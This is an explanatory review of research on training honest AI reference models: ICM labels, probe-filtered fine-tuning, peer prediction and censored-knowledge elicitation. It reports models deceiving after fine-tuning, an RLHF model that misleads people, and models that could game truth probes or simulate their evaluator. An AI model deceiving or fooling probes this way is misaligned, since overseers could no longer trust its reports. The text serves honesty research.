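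## Does training on elicited beliefs make a model say them?

Training on elicited beliefs makes a model say more of them, but not all. Models trained on text they believe make fewer false claims, and training a model to be honest about ordinary subjects can lead it to state facts it withholds about sensitive ones. Training a model on answers it believes are false can make it behave worse in general. Even perfect feedback doesn't guarantee that a model learns to report its own beliefs instead of predicting what its evaluator thinks.

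### From a reading to a reference model

A probe might show that a model believes a jacket is not waterproof while the model tells customers that the jacket is waterproof. The probe only scores claims, like the Scientist AI's Predictor, so it cannot serve as a reference. Similarly, a model trained with ICM to judge claims may correctly label the claim that the jacket is waterproof as false and still write a false advertisement when prompted for one.

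Getting from a reading to a reference takes three steps:

1. Elicit labels for a set of claims or answers.
2. Fine-tune the base model on the answers labelled true, or train a reward model on the labels and use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the model's answers.
3. Freeze the result and use it as the reference in later training.

With a reward model, the formula for the optimal policy applies twice. Let h be the extra reward for honesty in the elicitation stage and ℓ the extra reward for lying in the later stage, with penalty strengths β₁ and β₂. If both stages reach their optimum, the final odds of a lie are

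$$\frac{P(\text{lie})}{P(\text{honest})}=\frac{\pi_0(\text{lie})}{\pi_0(\text{honest})}\times\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell}{\beta_2}-\frac{h}{\beta_1}\right)$$

where π₀ is the base model. Suppose the base model lies 10% of the time. An honesty advantage of 3β₁ cuts that to about 0.6%, and a later lying advantage of 3β₂ brings it back to 10%. If the elicitation method has mistaken the lie for the model's belief, h is negative. The reference then lies 69% of the time, and the final policy 98%. Mistakes in elicitation therefore add to the later pressure to lie.

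### An assistant trained on its own judgements

Wen and colleagues, who developed ICM, used it to make a reward model from the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet. They built 5,000 comparisons, each with the claim that one reply was more helpful, harmless and honest than another. The pretrained model labelled these claims through ICM, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those labels. They trained a second reward model on production-grade human labels, then used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

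A production-grade Claude 4 Opus reward model scored both assistants' replies to prompts from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. Their average scores were about equal. The assistant trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on the chat prompts.

The underlying reward models were less evenly matched. The ICM version picked the better of two replies about 79% of the time, and the version trained on 5,000 human labels did better on average. On two hard sets of comparisons, most of the reward models tested scored close to chance, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM had the advantage when human labels were scarce. With 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, it beat training on 512 human labels by 6%.

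This is the most realistic test of the route so far, but it provides little evidence about honesty. Honesty was one of three qualities in a single comparison, and the researchers did not score it separately. The final judge was another reward model, so an assistant that had learned to write convincing falsehoods might have scored well. Also, like human labellers, Sonnet sees only the text of the replies it compares, not the beliefs of whoever wrote them. Its labels can favour replies that match its own beliefs, which encourages honesty only if the assistant shares those beliefs. The assistant plausibly does here, because it and Sonnet came from the same pretrained model.

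Wen and colleagues also suggest running the procedure separately for each principle in a written constitution. A developer could use this to train a reward model for honesty alone. People would still have to write the principle and check that the model interprets it as they intended.

### Training on text the model believes

Fine-tuning on selected text is simpler. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares training a model on Wikipedia with training it on its own writing. In the main experiment, three chat models of about 7 billion parameters each wrote ten biographies of every person on a list. Another model split the biographies into single claims. A filter removed some claims, and a language model joined the rest into new biographies for fine-tuning.

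One filter kept only the claims that Wikipedia supported. The other used a probe, which predicted from the model's activations whether each claim was true. The table shows the percentage of the fine-tuned models' claims about new people that Wikipedia supported.

| Training text | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
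| Own writing, random claims | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
| Own writing, claims Wikipedia supports | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Own writing, claims the probe accepts | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

The probe's selections contained more errors than Wikipedia's, yet they produced more accurate models. The likely reason is that training a model on facts it hasn't already learned teaches it to state guesses as fact. Earlier studies of short answers had suggested the same.

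The first row overstates the gain, because fine-tuning also made the biographies much shorter. Mistral's biographies went from 63 claims to about 10, and it declined to answer 29% of the time, up from 1%. Training on random claims had similar effects on length and refusals, so the fairest measure of the probe's contribution is the rise from 53.4% to 76.6%. The probe's advantage over the Wikipedia filter was six to eight percentage points on medical terms and three or less on the plots of books and films.

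The method still needs labels. The researchers trained the biography probes on claims about 250 other people, using labels from a program that checked the claims against Wikipedia. No person had to judge the model's honesty, but the probes learned to predict whether Wikipedia supports a claim, which may differ from whether the model believes it. A developer could try using a probe trained without labels instead. The earlier results on prominent features are a reason to test such a probe carefully, because one that tracked formal style would select formal claims.

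### Training a model to say what it disbelieves

Errors in elicited labels can do more than teach a model a few falsehoods. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers, none harmful in itself, into five levels of wrongness. For example, a mildly wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and the most wrong answer has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

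The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on the mildest mathematical errors, and to over 60% after training on the worst, with little loss of general ability. In all four subjects, the less the original model believed the training answers, the more misaligned it became after training on them.

The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers when asked open questions, but their multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the right ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think this inconsistency causes the misalignment. Another possible explanation is that the models may have learned to imitate people who are joking or don't care about the truth, since absurd answers usually come from such people.

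A second experiment makes the first explanation more likely. It covered 12 recent events for which the model strongly favoured the true account. For each event, the researchers generated two sets of training answers stating the same falsehood. For one set, they used a prompt that told the model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they used a prompt that described a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed both prompts before training.

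They then used a truth probe to measure how much of the original belief had survived:

$$\text{surviving belief}=\frac{\text{average score of true statements}-\text{average score of false ones}}{\text{standard deviation of scores on unrelated prompts}}$$

A high value means the model still represents the true account while stating the false one. Among models trained on the instructed falsehoods, surviving belief correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. The story-like version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, and most of those models had come to represent the falsehood as true. The two sets also differed in wording, which may account for some of the difference.

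Standard checks would not have found the problem. Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful content, flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of these false datasets, and GPT-4o flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of the examples in datasets of openly harmful medical and financial advice. Persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, did respond to the falsehoods, but they could not show which version caused more misalignment.

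These results matter most when an elicitation method picks out popular opinion instead of the model's own, more accurate belief, because the damage from training could then spread to other subjects. Training on a misconception that matches the model's actual belief should cause less of this wider damage.

The size of the risk is uncertain because every answer in the harmful training sets was wrong, whereas a reasonable elicitation method would produce mostly correct labels. The experiments also used only one kind of fine-tuning, on models from two families, and did not test models that reason before answering.

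### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Another approach rewards honest answers without separately reading the model's beliefs. It comes from peer prediction, a technique economists developed to get honest reports from people when nobody can check the answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted it to language models.

Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer, first without help and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert read earns a score for the improvement. For participant s, the total over all targets t and experts j is

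$$S_s=\sum_t\sum_j\big[\log P_j(A_t\mid A_s)-\log P_j(A_t)\big]$$

where A is a participant's answer. If reading an answer raises the expert's probability for the target from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, it earns log 4, or about 1.4. If it lowers the probability to 1 in 2,000, the score is about −0.7. An honest solution to a mathematics problem should help the expert predict what other honest solvers wrote, and may even suggest where weaker solvers went wrong. A misleading solution should help less.

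Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs, no participant can expect to gain by lying when the others are honest. This is because, with accurate experts, an honest answer's expected score is the mutual information between two participants' beliefs, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other, and distorting an answer cannot add information. They also prove that this holds approximately for models with different priors if there are enough participants and experts.

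Honesty is not the only stable outcome. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert knew it, their answers would be just as informative and earn the same scores. CCS has the same weakness, but here, as with ICM, the model has already learned what the words mean, which should favour the honest outcome. However, the theorems do not cover participants that coordinate their lies.

To test the method in training, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, without using known correct answers. The scores came from four copies of Llama, one instructed to deceive, and an expert with 135 million parameters. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge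 the answers.

The same training hardly changed ordinary Llama. It restored honesty in a model that had recently learned to deceive, but there is no evidence that it would make a typical starting model much more honest.

The weak expert seems to have been an advantage. It depends more on a participant's answer than a strong expert, which can often work out the answer alone, and this widens the gap between helpful and misleading answers. In one comparison, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. Deception was also easier to detect with weaker experts when one participant was the model that Wen, Zhong and colleagues had trained with human feedback and found to mislead people.

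Across groups of questions, the correlation between average score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Common misconceptions are likely to arise in general knowledge, and a popular mistake can be a good predictor of what other models will write.

The method can also fail when too many participants lie. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned higher scores when two or more of the four participants were deceptive. The method worked better with a 360-million-parameter expert, although results were mixed when three of the four lied. A developer using several copies of one model as participants would need some reason to think most of them were honest.

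### Recovering what a model withholds

Most of these experiments create dishonesty on purpose. Models from Chinese developers are a more natural test, because their training leads them to refuse or give false answers on politically sensitive subjects. These models sometimes answer correctly, which shows they have the knowledge.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) wrote 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They took more than 1,500 facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, which is not censored on these subjects, and had another model check them. They counted how many of these facts two Qwen3 models revealed.

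One technique was to fine-tune the models on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects. In some examples, the assistant answered honestly although the system prompt encouraged deception, and in others it admitted to an earlier deception. After this training, the 8-billion-parameter model revealed 73% of the facts, up from 26%. A fact counted as revealed if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it over ten replies to each question, so a single reply would usually reveal less.

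The training data did not mention the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model. This is encouraging for an honest reference, because it suggests that honesty can spread from questions developers can check to questions they cannot. But some of the improvement may come from weaker censorship rather than greater honesty, because fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also made the replies more truthful, though less so than honesty data did.

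The models could also recognise many of their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented a model's own reply as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models did almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini. Asking for a confession was less reliable, and the 8-billion-parameter model confessed more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. Developers who want labels from a model should therefore ask it to judge the text without saying who wrote it.

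Casademunt and colleagues suggest that good lie detectors could replace correct answers in future honesty training. A developer could have a model classify its own replies, fine-tune it on those it judged accurate, and freeze the resulting model. The researchers tested detection and honesty training separately, so it is still unknown whether combining them this way works. None of their techniques removed every falsehood.

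More recent work shows that training on a model's own output can reduce lying under pressure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods for ten kinds of misbehaviour. One was deception, defined as stating under pressure something the model privately knows to be false. The agents could not use a stronger model as a teacher, and 74% of all their methods used text the target model had written.

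The best method for deception also worked on a benchmark the agents had not seen, in conversations with an AI auditor, and on a model 4.5 times as large as the original target, Gemma 2 2B, which is very small. The training data did not need human labels, but the agents chose among methods using benchmark scores, so the process still needed a way to measure deception. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement lasts through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the pressure an honest reference is supposed to resist.

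### Why perfect feedback is not enough

These experiments measure how far honest behaviour spreads beyond the training examples. Friedl and colleagues prove that feedback on a model's behaviour cannot guarantee that the behaviour spreads correctly. In their example, a model uses weather instruments to answer questions, and its developers want its own best guess even about things no instrument measures, such as whether the sun was shining.

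Suppose that every instrument works during training and that the evaluator's conclusions are always correct. Two different models would then earn perfect scores:

- an honest model, which reports what it believes about the weather;
- an evaluation simulator, which predicts what the evaluator will conclude and says that.

After training, the wind gauge jams at zero during a gale. The model has learned about the fault, but the evaluator would still trust the gauge. The honest model therefore reports wind, while the simulator reports calm air.

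Bayes' rule shows why more feedback of the same kind would not have helped:

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{feedback})}{P(\text{simulator}\mid\text{feedback})}=\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{simulator})}\times\frac{P(\text{feedback}\mid\text{honest})}{P(\text{feedback}\mid\text{simulator})}$$

Both models give the same answers throughout training, so the last fraction is 1 no matter how many days the training covers, and the odds don't change.

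The theorem has three main conditions: the reward follows the evaluator's best guess, the evaluator is right throughout training but wrong in some other situation, and the training method does not favor any model over others that do equally well in training. Under these conditions, training may produce the simulator, but the theorem does not establish how likely this is.

Real training rarely meets the third condition exactly, because the starting model and the learning algorithm both favour some solutions over others. The choice of pretraining data might therefore help. If a base model has learned to associate its role as an assistant with people who report what they believe, fine-tuning may be more likely to produce the honest model. A KL penalty helps less than one might expect, because developers normally compute it on the training questions, where the honest model and the simulator give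 the same answers and so receive the same penalty.

The proof also makes the developer's problem easier by assuming that the model and the people questioning it divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. An advanced model might use concepts that have no human equivalent, which would make it unclear what an honest answer was. On the other hand, the proof covers models that respond optimally to every change in their environment. Today's models do not, so they may end up as neither perfect reporters nor perfect simulators.

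### Do label-free methods escape the theorem?

The theorem can still apply without human labels, because the evaluator need not be a person. If a developer rewards a model for agreeing with ICM's labels, ICM is the evaluator, and the model could learn to say either what it believes or what ICM would label as true. These differ wherever ICM's labels follow a professor's opinion or a popular myth. If those errors also occur during training and follow a pattern the model can learn, Friedl and colleagues' other theorem applies, and every fully capable model simulates ICM instead of saying what it believes.

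Label-free methods can still make training more likely to produce the honest model. Human evaluators can give reliable feedback only on questions that people can check. If elicitation works on harder questions, developers can include them in training, which leaves fewer situations where the honest model and the simulator would differ. This helps only if the labels are right on the questions where nobody can verify them.

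The theorem is less likely to apply to probes, because it concerns feedback that depends only on behaviour. The honest model and the simulator could produce the same answer in different ways, and a probe might detect the difference. Friedl and colleagues mention feedback from interpretability methods as future work but do not prove that it would succeed. Such feedback would fail if the probe tracked the evaluator's opinion, because training would then reward the simulator.

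Training can also change a probe's readings. If the reward depends on a probe, a model can earn it by being honest or by altering its activations so that a lie looks true to the probe. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues saw readings change even though they did not base any reward on the probe. As they trained models on worse answers, their truth probe became less able to distinguish such answers from correct ones, while multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the correct answers. A developer who looked only at the probe might have concluded that the models' beliefs had changed.

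One precaution is to read the beliefs from a frozen copy of the original model and use them only to select training text, as *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* does. Training then doesn't directly reward the model for changing the probe's reading. But the model still learns from text that passed a filter, so it could learn to write what the filter accepts.

Before freezing a reference model, a developer can test whether it is simulating the evaluator by giving it information the evaluator lacks. In the weather example, a second station's report could show that the wind gauge has jammed. If the model still reports calm air, it is probably simulating the evaluator. Training on such cases would correct that error, but it would also give the model a better-informed evaluator to simulate, so the developer would need to hold some cases out for the final test.
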